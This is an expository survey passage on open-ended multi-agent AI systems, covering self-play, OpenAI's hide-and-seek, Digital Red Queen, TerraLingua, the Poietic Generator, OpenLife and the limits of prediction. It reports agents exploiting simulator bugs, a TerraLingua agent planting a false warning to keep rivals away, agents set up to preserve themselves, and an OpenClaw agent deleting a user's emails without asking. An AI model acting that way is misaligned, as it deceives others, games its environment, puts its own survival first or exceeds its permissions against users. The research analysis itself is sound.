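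Suppose two agents play a game in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Agent A discovers a trap that B always falls into, so using the trap gives A a reward of 1. Once B learns to punish the trap, using it gives A −1. The reward function hasn't changed, but it now favours different behaviour. The score for Hintze's path-tracing agents was also hard-coded, and the behaviour it favoured also changed.

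Self-play makes use of this by training an agent against itself, its earlier versions or related agents. Kumar and colleagues list backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among its successes. One advantage is that the opponent is usually about as good as the learner. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game, so the results would not show which moves were better.

A disadvantage of self-play is that the reward stops measuring progress. If both agents improve equally fast, each keeps winning half the games, and the average reward stays at zero. Biologists call continual adaptation of this kind Red Queen dynamics, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. To find out whether an agent has improved, researchers need to test it against opponents from outside its training.

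In 2019 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind named the sequence of challenges that such agents create for one another an "autocurriculum". A curriculum is normally a series of tasks ordered by a teacher. In an autocurriculum, each agent's solution changes the problem facing the others, and their solutions then change the problem facing the first. Leibo and colleagues hoped this would reduce the need for people to keep inventing new tasks for learning systems, though a sequence of new challenges does not necessarily produce progress.

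### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a learner starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and always switches to the move that beats its previous one. Although each move beats the one before, the learner goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever.

Now suppose the learner chooses the move with the highest total score against all its predecessors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and keeps its current move if there is a tie.

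| Round | Predecessors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Choice against all predecessors | Choice against the latest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper | paper |
| 2 | 1 rock, 1 paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | paper | scissors |
| 3 | 1 rock, 2 paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | paper | rock |
| 4 | 1 rock, 3 paper | −3 | 1 | 2 | scissors | paper |

The learner then keeps playing scissors until round 10, when it switches to rock. By then it has changed its move three times, while a learner that faces only its latest predecessor has changed ten times. The first learner will keep switching, because no move beats both of the others, but it will do so less and less often. The shares of rock, paper and scissors in its history approach a third each, and no opponent can exploit a player who mixes the moves in those proportions.

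Richer games may contain a strategy that does well against all the others. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. Against rock it would score 1, the same as paper, so training against rock alone would not favour it over paper. Against one past opponent of each kind it would score 3 in total, while each ordinary move would score 0. Training against all past opponents can therefore favour a generalist when training against only the latest one would not.

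### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker and colleagues published in 2019. Small teams of hiders and seekers learned by self-play in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders were rewarded while they were all out of sight and penalized when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents could push objects and lock them in place but received no reward for doing so.

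Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders used boxes to block doorways and build shelters.
3. The seekers pushed ramps up to the walls and climbed over.
4. The hiders locked the ramps, or took them inside, before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
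6. The hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could move.

OpenAI had not planned for agents to ride boxes. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this while standing on a box and holding it, so the box moved too. Agents also found other gaps in the simulated physics. Some hiders pushed ramps out through the arena walls, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and keep running.

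Riding a box is a little like Layzell's radio, because both used a property that the designers had overlooked. But the radio depended on the physical ability of copper tracks to pick up radio waves, while box riding depended on a simplification in the code, which OpenAI could have edited.

The agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for using them, which supports Leibo and colleagues' idea. But OpenAI reported no seventh stage. Once the hiders had locked everything, the seekers had nothing left to climb or ride, and neither team could add a new kind of object to the arena. Every strategy also served the original reward, and competition changed only how the agents hid and sought.

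### Digital Red Queen and the drift towards generalists

Digital Red Queen, which uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, shows the effect of a growing list of opponents more clearly. People have written Core War programs since 1984, so researchers can test the evolved ones against hundreds of outside opponents.

In Core War, programs compete in a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and any program can overwrite any cell. One kind of instruction stops the process that executes it, so some programs attack by scattering this instruction through memory. Others copy themselves to many places or search for an opponent before attacking.

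In a battle between *N* programs that lasts *T* steps, the programs still running at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. If two programs both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second) and the loser scores 0.5. Programs therefore earn points by surviving and can earn more by eliminating opponents. The scoring rule never changes, but each new round adds the latest winner to the opponents.

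Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, which is ordinary optimisation against a fixed target. A program that the language model (GPT-4.1 mini) wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7 per cent of the human programs on average, and the best set of eight such programs together beat 22.1 per cent. The 294 evolved specialists, one for each human program, together beat 89.1 per cent, and they beat or drew with 283 programs in total. A human program counts towards that total if any one specialist beat or drew with it, which helps explain why the total is so much higher than the result for a single specialist, which beat or drew with only about 28 per cent.

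They then ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human programs. In separate versions, each new program faced only the latest winner, the last three winners or up to the last ten. Facing up to ten predecessors instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, by 77 per cent.

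Individual programs improved over many rounds even when they faced only the latest winner. This is surprising, since the rock-paper-scissors learner made no progress that way. One likely reason is that all previous winners served as starting material for each round, so they could influence a new program as its ancestors even when they were not among its opponents. One evolved program that Kumar and colleagues single out beat 80 per cent of the human-written programs and drew with another 4 per cent.

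Kumar and colleagues measured how similarly programs from separate runs behaved by comparing their scores against each of the human opponents. These scores varied less between runs in later rounds, but the programs' code, compared using a language model's numerical summaries, stayed as varied as before. The researchers liken this to convergent evolution, such as insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

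Some of the convergence may be a by-product of winning more often. Two unrelated programs that each beat a random half of the opponents will get different results against about half of them. If each beats a random 85 per cent, their results will differ against only about 26 per cent (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), even if they fight in different ways. This cannot explain convergence among programs that still lose most battles, but it makes the profiles an imperfect guide to how programs behave. A record of what programs do in memory during battles would be better evidence.

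The same language model also made the changes in every run, so its biases may have caused the convergence. Running the experiment with several models would test this. The convergence was weak. It was visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Programs that started many processes and used little memory tended to do best in competition, probably because an opponent has to stop every process to win. Among programs with few processes, those that spread widely through memory did better. One evolved program combined copying itself with scattering lethal instructions. The evolved programs combined tactics that human players already knew in useful ways. Digital Red Queen is good evidence that varied opponents produce robust programs, but much weaker evidence that competition keeps producing new kinds of program.

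### TerraLingua: a society without an assigned goal

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which language-model agents have to stay alive but have no assigned task. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 50 units of energy. They lose one unit per step and die when they run out or reach 100 steps. They can eat food, give energy away, steal it from a neighbour or use 50 units to produce an offspring. To live for 100 steps and reproduce once, an agent has to obtain about 100 units from food or other agents.

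Each agent has a list of personality traits, such as honesty and dominance, which its offspring inherit with random changes. Agents can also broadcast messages and write notes, which *TerraLingua* calls artifacts. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy these notes. The agents' neural networks never change, so notes are the main way for a discovery to outlive the agent that made it.

In the standard version, called Core, food is scarce and the prompt tells agents that they have "no set goal" and may choose their own. The researchers changed parts of this set-up and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

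| Version | What differs from Core | Mean length of run (steps) | Notes per agent | Mean length of longest chain of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages innovation | 108 | 9.6 | – |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| Abundance | Long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
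| Inert | Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

Agents formed chains of notes by reusing or developing earlier ones. These chains produced survival guides that combined advice from several sources, and a plan for sharing energy that grew out of early greetings. Agents also wrote guides that assigned jobs according to personality. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and stated in its recorded reasoning that it aimed to keep others away. Late in one run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to command hubs, others declaring independence, and later one threatening to destroy unauthorised collaborations.

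The Creative agents wrote the most but rarely looked for food or reproduced, so their populations soon died out. Populations lasted longest when agents could not read notes, but these agents helped one another less and stole energy more often, and their groups had less shared memory and division of labour. *TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when survival pressure, memory, motivation and access to notes are in balance, and that Core came closest to this balance.

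The support for this conclusion is uneven. The Inert version is the most informative comparison because it stops agents from reading notes but leaves the world and the prompt's motivation unchanged. Its chains were much shorter than Core's, even though its populations lived longer. But its longest chains still averaged 51 notes. Agents could have passed ideas on through messages and memory, and the language model that reconstructed the chains may sometimes have mistaken similar notes for descendants. A long chain alone therefore doesn't prove that agents built on one another's notes.

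The results for memory are also harder to interpret than they look. The Long memory version produced the longest chains of all, even though its runs lasted less than half as long as Core's. *TerraLingua* attributes the shorter runs to the extra load on the agents' reasoning, but this may reflect the limits of the particular model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, more than it reflects how societies of agents behave. A stronger model might easily handle 20 steps of history.

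The Abundance version also led to more aggression and territorial behaviour within groups. It changes both food and memory, so the fair comparison is with the Long memory version, which differs only in food. Even in that comparison, populations with plentiful food died out sooner, but with five runs per version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The analyst that reads the logs

A single run can produce thousands of notes, so the researchers used versions of Anthropic's Claude to analyse the logs. These models labelled behaviour, traced which notes had influenced which, and scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the same run. They worked only after a run had ended, so agents could not learn to tailor their behaviour to the models' judgements.

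Nearly all notes scored zero for novelty. In Core, only 0.21 per cent were in the highest range, compared with 1.06 per cent in Abundance. But a note written late in a long run has more earlier notes that it could resemble. If two runs each produce ten original ideas early on, those ideas make up 1 per cent of a run with 1,000 notes but only 0.2 per cent of a run with 5,000. We therefore cannot tell from the share of novel notes which version is more inventive. Counting the highly novel notes in each successive stretch of a run would be more useful, because it would show whether novelty was declining.

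*TerraLingua* argues that a system must produce novelty and also build on what it has already produced, since random noise is novel too. This second requirement resembles the learnability condition in the observer-based definition. The researchers did not run an equivalent of Bedau and colleagues' shadow, a control in which chance would decide which notes survived and which ones agents developed further. Some notes would have had many descendants even in that control.

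A similar problem affects the finding that, on average, 41 per cent of agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of agents outside. The researchers identified communities by who had met, talked, traded and exchanged notes, so members were already more likely to come across each other's notes.

### The Poietic Generator

TerraLingua's agents have to eat, but participants in the Poietic Generator, created by the artist and researcher Olivier Auber, do not. In this shared picture, used since the 1980s, each participant controls one square and everyone can see the whole. In one session with a kindergarten class, a child drew a small house, and within minutes the other children had copied it across the picture. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) reports the results of replacing the children with language-model agents, each controlling a square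 of 20 by 20 pixels.

He changed the instructions over four phases:

| Phase | What agents had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe the picture and do something together | Elaborate separate drawings |
| 2 | Describe the whole picture within a word limit, or else copy a neighbour | Simpler shared forms; some agents attracted more imitators |
| 3 | Make the whole picture more "unexpected" | Recognisable joint scenes, such as a cat drinking milk |
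| 4 | Do the same, and also predict how the picture would change, with a public ranking of the best predictors | Temporary leaders and followers |

Auber takes his measure of unexpectedness from the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles:

*U* = *C*_w − *C*_d

Here *C*_w is the complexity of producing a picture and *C*_d is the complexity of describing it. Suppose nine agents share 3,600 black-or-white pixels. Random noise takes 3,600 bits to produce and about 3,600 to describe, so *U* is near zero. An all-black picture is easy to produce and to describe, so *U* is again near zero. A detailed picture of a cat might take 3,000 bits to produce, but someone who knows what cats look like could describe it in perhaps 50, which gives a *U* of 2,950. In the experiment, language models estimated these quantities.

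In the fourth phase, the agents that predicted best attracted followers. The followers copied the leaders' patterns, which made those patterns more common and therefore easier to predict. The leaders lost their position when a new pattern took hold elsewhere in the picture. Auber concludes that a network of equal agents with no objective produced a hierarchy on its own, and suggests that such inequality may be unavoidable when agents predict and imitate one another.

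However, by the fourth phase the agents had been told to predict well, could see who predicted best, and had a way to follow the leaders, so a hierarchy is hardly surprising. Auber raises this objection himself and replies that some agents already had more imitators in the second phase, before there was any ranking.

That reply needs a comparison with chance. If each of nine agents copies one of the other eight at random, on average about three agents have no imitators in a given cycle and two or three have at least two. The inequality Auber saw also persisted from one cycle to the next, but chance could produce some of that persistence too, because each copy of a pattern exposes more neighbours to it. A shadow version in which agents chose at random whom to copy would show how much of the inequality chance doesn't explain.

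Auber calls the experiments preliminary. Each involved nine to 25 agents and lasted about an hour. All the agents and evaluators in the fourth phase used the same model, so an agent may have been easy to predict simply because its predictor tended to respond the same way. He also did not control for an agent's position in the picture or in the prompt. The experiments help identify what to test, but they do not establish that hierarchy is inevitable.

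### Does "no objective" mean no objective?

Researchers use "no objective" to mean that agents have no common task, that no score decides which agents survive, or that nothing favours one behaviour over another. TerraLingua has no common task and no fitness function, but it does have realised fitness, because agents that find food can leave more descendants. *TerraLingua* calls the evolution of its personality traits extrinsic because the simulator hard-codes reproduction and mutation. But the selection is intrinsic in the same sense as Tierra's, because agents compete for limited food as Tierra's organisms compete for memory.

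The Poietic Generator's agents neither die nor reproduce, so realised fitness applies only to the patterns they draw. Agents copy some patterns more often than others, and the kindergarten house spread this way even though nobody had asked for houses.

Prompts can act as objectives too. TerraLingua's standard prompt lists exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting as possible goals. Removing this passage cut the number of notes per agent by more than half, and replacing it with encouragement to innovate nearly doubled it. Even without the passage, the prompt calls each agent a "living being" and warns that it will die without energy. The standard personality also includes a fertility trait, which the prompt describes as a desire to reproduce. This trait never starts below the middle of its scale.

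The effects of training are harder to remove than those of a prompt. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, propose groups of language-model agents as a new medium for artificial life, partly because such agents can decline to act and are not optimised for a fixed reward while they run. But developers optimised the underlying model before the run. *TerraLingua* attributes its agents' cooperativeness partly to training on human feedback, and adds personality traits such as dominance to counteract it. Najarro and colleagues likewise accept that norms and specialised roles in such groups depend on what the models learned in training.

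The first phase of the Poietic Generator shows how hard it is to identify the source of a behaviour. Auber thinks the agents drew elaborate separate pictures partly because the companies that run language models profit from long outputs. Training that rewards detailed answers would explain the drawings just as well, whatever the companies' motives. Comparing models with different training would help narrow down the cause, as would asking the same model for short answers without telling it to copy anyone.

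Survival rules are another source of direction. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks without an assigned task. Every call to the language model used some of an agent's monthly budget, and running out counted as death. The researchers also removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The first agent was scheduled to wake every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. When mass posting brought little response, the agents turned to more distinctive writing and to building relationships.

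Masumori and colleagues avoid giving the agents a single numerical reward because they think it would reintroduce a fixed objective. Instead, a language model assesses each agent's recent experience in words, and recurring lessons can enter a written policy, which the agent may follow or ignore. A written assessment allows for more kinds of success than a score does. It still favours behaviour that the model has learned to rate as sensible, and the budget favours staying alive regardless of the assessment.

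| System | Instruction or aim | What has consequences during the run | What the evaluation affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Stay hidden, or find the hiders | Being seen | The agents' networks |
| Digital Red Queen | Survive and crash opponents | Battles | Which programs remain |
| TerraLingua (Core) | Choose your own goals | Energy and age | Only the researchers' account |
| Poietic Generator, phase 1 | Do something together | Nothing but the shared picture | No evaluation |
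| Poietic Generator, phase 4 | Be unexpected together and predict well | A public ranking | Whom agents follow |
| OpenLife | Keep going | A limited budget | The agent's written policy |

The results still have value despite these influences. Nobody told TerraLingua's agents to write a survival guide, just as nobody told Tierra's organisms to become parasites. But Tierra's ancestor contained no description of parasitism, whereas language models are trained on text about survival guides, constitutions and rebellions. When their agents write a manifesto, they may be inventing an institution or repeating a familiar story from that text. Najarro and colleagues recommend checking that a result still holds when incidental parts of the set-up change. For a society of language-model agents, this should include changing the model and rewording the prompt.

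The analyst can make the same mistake as the agents' readers, because it learned from similar texts. It classed the order to report to a command hub as governance, but that does not show that any agent obeyed. The order gave the hub's location as (0, 6), and TerraLingua's agents measure coordinates from their current position. An agent could work out the right cell if it read the note where its author wrote it, but would end up elsewhere if it carried the note away or forgot to correct for its own movement. Counting how many agents arrived at the hub would be a better test of governance.

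## How far can open-ended systems be predicted?

How far an open-ended system can be predicted depends on what one tries to predict about it. OpenAI had not planned for its hide-and-seek agents to ride boxes, but it could safely have predicted that the seekers would try to get past the hiders' walls. For Tierra, one could try to predict the exact contents of memory at every step of a run, or statistics such as how many runs out of a hundred will produce parasites, or one could watch a run and keep predicting only what will happen next.

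### The exact course of a run

Anyone who has Tierra's program, its starting state and its random numbers can compute the exact contents of memory after any given number of steps by running the program. But there may be no quicker way to find them, and some questions have no time limit, such as whether a certain kind of organism will ever appear.

Researchers call a computation irreducible if no shortcut gives its result without running it, and Bedau calls such results weakly emergent. Predicting them takes a lot of computation, but it is still possible. For example, a Core War battle in Digital Red Queen lasts at most 80,000 steps, so one can always find the winner by running it.

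Undecidability is a stricter limit. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

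*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) applies this result to evolution. In the paper, a system counts as adapted when a short program can compute a description of the environment from the system's state. In one of the paper's constructions, the system adapts only once some other program has stopped, so predicting whether it will ever adapt means predicting whether that program will stop. Chaos ruins a forecast through small errors in measuring the starting state, but here the forecaster cannot answer even with complete knowledge of the system.

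"Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence" considers systems that keep adapting to a changing environment while their adapted states become more complex, without large drops. It proves that no program can calculate, for every *i*, when such a system's *i*-th adaptation will occur. Its measures of complexity count only structure, so a random string scores low.

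To see why, suppose a 1,000-bit program, including the system's own rules, could do so. That program and the number *i* would then fully describe the *i*-th adapted state. The digits of most large numbers have no pattern, so most values of *i* add randomness to the description but hardly any structure. The structure in those states would stay near 1,000 bits however large *i* became, so complexity could not have kept growing.

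The theorem assumes infinitely many possible states. A real computer has finitely many, so a deterministic run must eventually repeat itself, and in principle one could answer any question about the run by continuing it until it repeats. This is impractical for Tierra, whose memory has 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary programs may not be able to meet the theorem's conditions. The only example Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give is uncomputable, because running it would require solving the halting problem. If a system and its environment are both computable, one can run them and keep testing every short program on every state, gradually listing the adapted states. The theorem implies that no program can produce an endless list of this kind, so it seems such a system could meet the definition only if researchers ignored some of its adapted states. The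 theorem shows how demanding this definition of open-endedness is, but it reveals little about Tierra or Avida.

### The same limits with an objective

These arguments all hold whether or not the system has an objective. If a fitness function awarded a point each time the system adapted, it would still be undecidable whether the system ever earns a point.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove a less artificial result about learning in games with fixed payoffs. They use the replicator equation, a standard model of both learning and evolution, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If *xᵢ* is the share of strategy *i*, then

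rate of change of *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* × (payoff of *i* − average payoff)

Suppose half of a population plays rock, 30 per cent plays paper and 20 per cent plays scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average payoff over the whole population is zero, so rock's share falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Paper's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so its share rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

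Andrade and colleagues show that, given a suitable, much larger table of payoffs, the changing shares can carry out any computation that a computer can. No program can therefore always determine whether the shares will ever reach a given region. In particular, no program can always tell whether learning will get close to an equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy. The proof requires continuous time. For learning in separate steps, as computers do it, they show only that the process can imitate computations of limited length, and they leave the unlimited case open.

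How hard a system is to predict in the long term depends on how much computation its rules allow, not on whether it has a fitness function. Evolution under a fitness function that counts the ones in a bit string is easy to predict, and so is a row of cells that blinks on and off with no objective. These limits on prediction do not favour either the Darwinian or the creative-emergence answer, because selection among fixed elements can have undecidable results, and an undecidable result need not contain a new kind of thing.

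### Is open-ended AI unpredictable by definition?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Under the observer-based definition, an observer who stops learning will always encounter later outputs that are harder to predict. They infer that this observer will assign those outputs lower and lower probabilities, and conclude that people have limited ability to anticipate harmful outcomes. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least suggests which behaviour to expect.

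The novelty condition applies only to an observer who has stopped learning. In the earlier example, where each proof relies on all previous lemmas, someone who stops reading falls further behind with every proof, but someone who keeps reading always knows the lemmas used in the next one. The system is open-ended even though an up-to-date observer never makes an error about the next step. The definition limits how far ahead an observer can predict from old information, but it allows accurate short-term forecasts.

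Errors can also rise forever without becoming large. Suppose an observer who is *d* steps behind has an expected error of

0.1 × (1 − 1/*d*)

The error is 0.05 at two steps, 0.09 at ten and 0.099 at a hundred. It meets both the novelty and the learnability conditions but never reaches 0.1. If the error is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what actually happened, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.90. The outputs never become hard to predict, even though the error keeps rising.

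The inference from error to probability fails too. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss means a higher probability, which is true of log loss for a single outcome but not for averages:

| Output | Probability given to what happens | Expected log loss | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.9 in 80% of cases, 0.001 in the other 20% | 1.47 | 0.72 |

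The later output has a higher expected loss, as the novelty condition requires, but also a higher expected probability. Log loss penalises badly missed outcomes so heavily that a few outweigh many good predictions. One can repair the argument by stating its conclusion in terms of loss. The example still matters for safety because a system can become easier to predict most of the time while its occasional surprises get worse.

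The harm a system's outputs do may be predictable even if their form is not. A beginner cannot predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win. Digital Red Queen may evolve Core War programs that nobody foresaw, but those programs can only overwrite cells in a simulated memory. Sheth and colleagues define risk separately, as the harm an observer expects from an output. They say a safety check fails if it approves one output and a later one exceeds the acceptable risk, but the novelty condition does not imply that any such output exists. They accept that, similarly, novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will lose alignment with human values over time.

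One of their examples shows a different problem. An agent built with OpenClaw, software for running autonomous language-model agents, began deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when its memory filled up and the software condensed the contents. Deleting emails is a familiar behaviour and probably a foreseeable risk of giving an agent access to an inbox. The safeguard failed in an unexpected way, but that can also happen in systems that are not open-ended.

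The contrast with fixed rewards is only partly right. One could predict from OpenAI's rewards what the hide-and-seek agents would get better at, but not that they would ride boxes to do it. The argument is still a useful warning that a safety test done today becomes less and less informative about what the system will do later. The definition doesn't specify when the test stops being useful.

### What happens when evolution runs again

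The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if its history were replayed. According to Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, natural selection could make outcomes repeatable if only a few good solutions exist. But outcomes may also depend on accidents such as the order in which mutations appear.

Researchers often describe the outcome of evolution in terms of adaptation, chance and history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* defines history as differences in the genetic starting points of populations, and chance as random differences in which mutations arise and succeed. Suppose researchers start three populations from organism A, which has a fitness of 2, and three from organism B, which has a fitness of 6. The populations evolve separately until A's descendants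 have fitnesses of 9, 10 and 11, and B's have 13, 14 and 15. The average gain of 8 reflects adaptation, the spread within each trio reflects chance, and the gap of 4 between the trios' averages reflects history. Someone who knew a population's ancestor could predict its final fitness to within 1. Without that knowledge, even the best single guess, 12, could be off by 3.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami moved copies of evolved populations into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the old and new environments were very different, and history mattered more when they were similar. In both cases, populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that no longer earned rewards. A forecaster could therefore expect unrewarded functions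 to disappear, but would need to know a population's past to predict its fitness well.

*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) studied selection on traits that share genes, so that a change in one trait can alter another. It found that detailed information about the fitness landscape, or which genotypes do well, also helped predict the result. Even strong overlap between the traits' genes usually did not constrain evolution for long, because new mutations provided ways around it.

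The EQU experiments in Avida show how such forecasts depend on conditions. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that earned rewards for all nine tasks. A reasonable forecast for another population under the same rules would be a 46 per cent chance of evolving EQU, give or take roughly 13 percentage points because there were only 50 runs. That forecast would be badly wrong under two other conditions the researchers tested. EQU never evolved when they removed the rewards for simpler tasks, and it became much more common when they limited the resources.

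Repeated runs also provide frequencies only for outcomes someone has thought to count. Before Tierra's first run, nobody had a frequency for parasites. After seeing them once, Ray could look for them in later runs, and their regular appearance made them predictable. An outcome that surprises researchers in a first run can therefore become predictable, provided they can run the system again before its behaviour matters.

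### Predicting performance from code

Researchers can also try to predict how well a program will perform without running it. Kumar and colleagues applied a linear model to the code of Core War programs, and it accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in performance among programs not used for fitting (test *R*² = 0.461). When a smaller language model summarised the code, the test *R*² was 0.442.

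The model's typical error is about 73 per cent (√(1 − 0.461)) of the error from guessing the average for every program. If guessing the average were typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the model would be wrong by nearly 15. That is too inaccurate to choose between two similar programs, but the model could help discard weak ones before testing.

The result is still notable, because small changes to a program can completely change how a battle goes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that better predictors would challenge the common intuition, which they trace to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, that a complex system can't be predicted without running it in full. But this irreducibility concerns exact results, and an average over hundreds of battles can be predictable even if individual moves can't be predicted.

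The linear model was also tested on an easier task than forecasting evolution. It predicted how existing programs would perform against a fixed set of opponents, not which program would evolve next. Programs from the same run are often closely related, so a stricter test would fit the model on some runs and evaluate it on others.

### Predicting a group from its members

Researchers can put the same language-model agent in the same situation hundreds of times, which they cannot do with people. To predict what a group of agents will do, they also need to measure how the agents respond to one another, because adding up the preferences of isolated agents is not enough. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can amplify the biases of individual agents, overturn them, or create a bias in a group whose members have none.

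Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for posts spreading through networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent sees a political post and learns that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows support it, then decides whether to share it. The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k* to estimate *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability of sharing. An agent gets another chance whenever one more contact shares the post, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

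1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

If an agent's three contacts shared a post one after another, and its chance of sharing was 10 per cent after the first, 30 per cent after the second and 80 per cent after the third, its total chance of sharing would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 87 per cent. Baumann and Starnini used these totals to calculate how far each post would spread. Their predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed before it spread widely, although one or two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

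The predictions worked only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Averaging away this difference changed the predicted reach by 17 to 38 percentage points on networks with a few highly connected agents. It usually made posts seem to spread too easily, but it made a post about gun rights on a sparse network seem to spread less easily than it did, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

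Baumann and Starnini point out that close agreement was to be expected, because their agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers. They tested one language model, one prompt and four posts. The measurements took about two million queries for each post. A full run on their most uneven type of network needs at most about 6,000 decisions, so the measurements for each post took as many queries as over 300 runs. But the same measurements then apply to any network in which agents have similar numbers of contacts.

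When agents do remember, observing them first may help a forecaster. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) analysed 9,455 published simulations in which 32 agents repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. He fitted simple statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then ran the models on their own predictions to generate whole simulations. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved individual predictions in all 16 settings. In the pooled results, it also improved group forecasts on new questions, but the benefit varied with the conditions.

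Better individual predictions do not guarantee better group forecasts. Suppose one model overestimates every agent's chance of agreeing by 1 percentage point, and a second overestimates it by 5 points for half the agents and underestimates it by 5 for the rest. The first model is more accurate about each agent, but its errors all go in the same direction, so it overestimates how many agents will agree at the next step. The second model's errors cancel out in that total.

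Itkin gives a formula for the worst case. If agents update independently given the past, and each prediction diverges from the truth by an average of *δ*, then after *T* rounds with *N* agents

error in the forecast ≤ range × √(*NTδ*/2)

Here *δ* is the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and "range" is the highest possible value of the quantity being forecast minus the lowest. With 32 agents, eight rounds and *δ* = 0.001, the forecast of the average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1 could be wrong by up to 0.72. With 1,000 agents, the limit exceeds the length of the scale and is therefore uninformative. The actual error may be much smaller, but finding out requires testing the group forecast directly.

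In another test, on 24 new statements, Itkin compared forecasts made at the start with forecasts made after observing three rounds. For groups of agents based on the model Qwen, past opinions helped the forecasts made after three rounds. But an even simpler two-state model, fitted to the same rounds, did better than the network model with a basic adjustment. Recent observations can therefore be useful even without a detailed model of who influences whom, though waiting for them leaves less time to act on the forecast.

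In both studies, agents chose between two options that the researchers had fixed in advance. TerraLingua's agents could write any kind of note, so a forecaster could not list all the possibilities, but may still be able to estimate how often something new will appear. Suppose the forecaster has sorted 1,000 notes into kinds, and 30 of those kinds have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next note will be of a new kind at about 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. This assumes that the notes come from an unchanging source, which is doubtful when agents build on one another's work, so the forecaster would have to keep checking the estimate against new notes. The estimate also does not show what the new kind will be or whether it will be harmful.

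## How far can open-ended systems be controlled?

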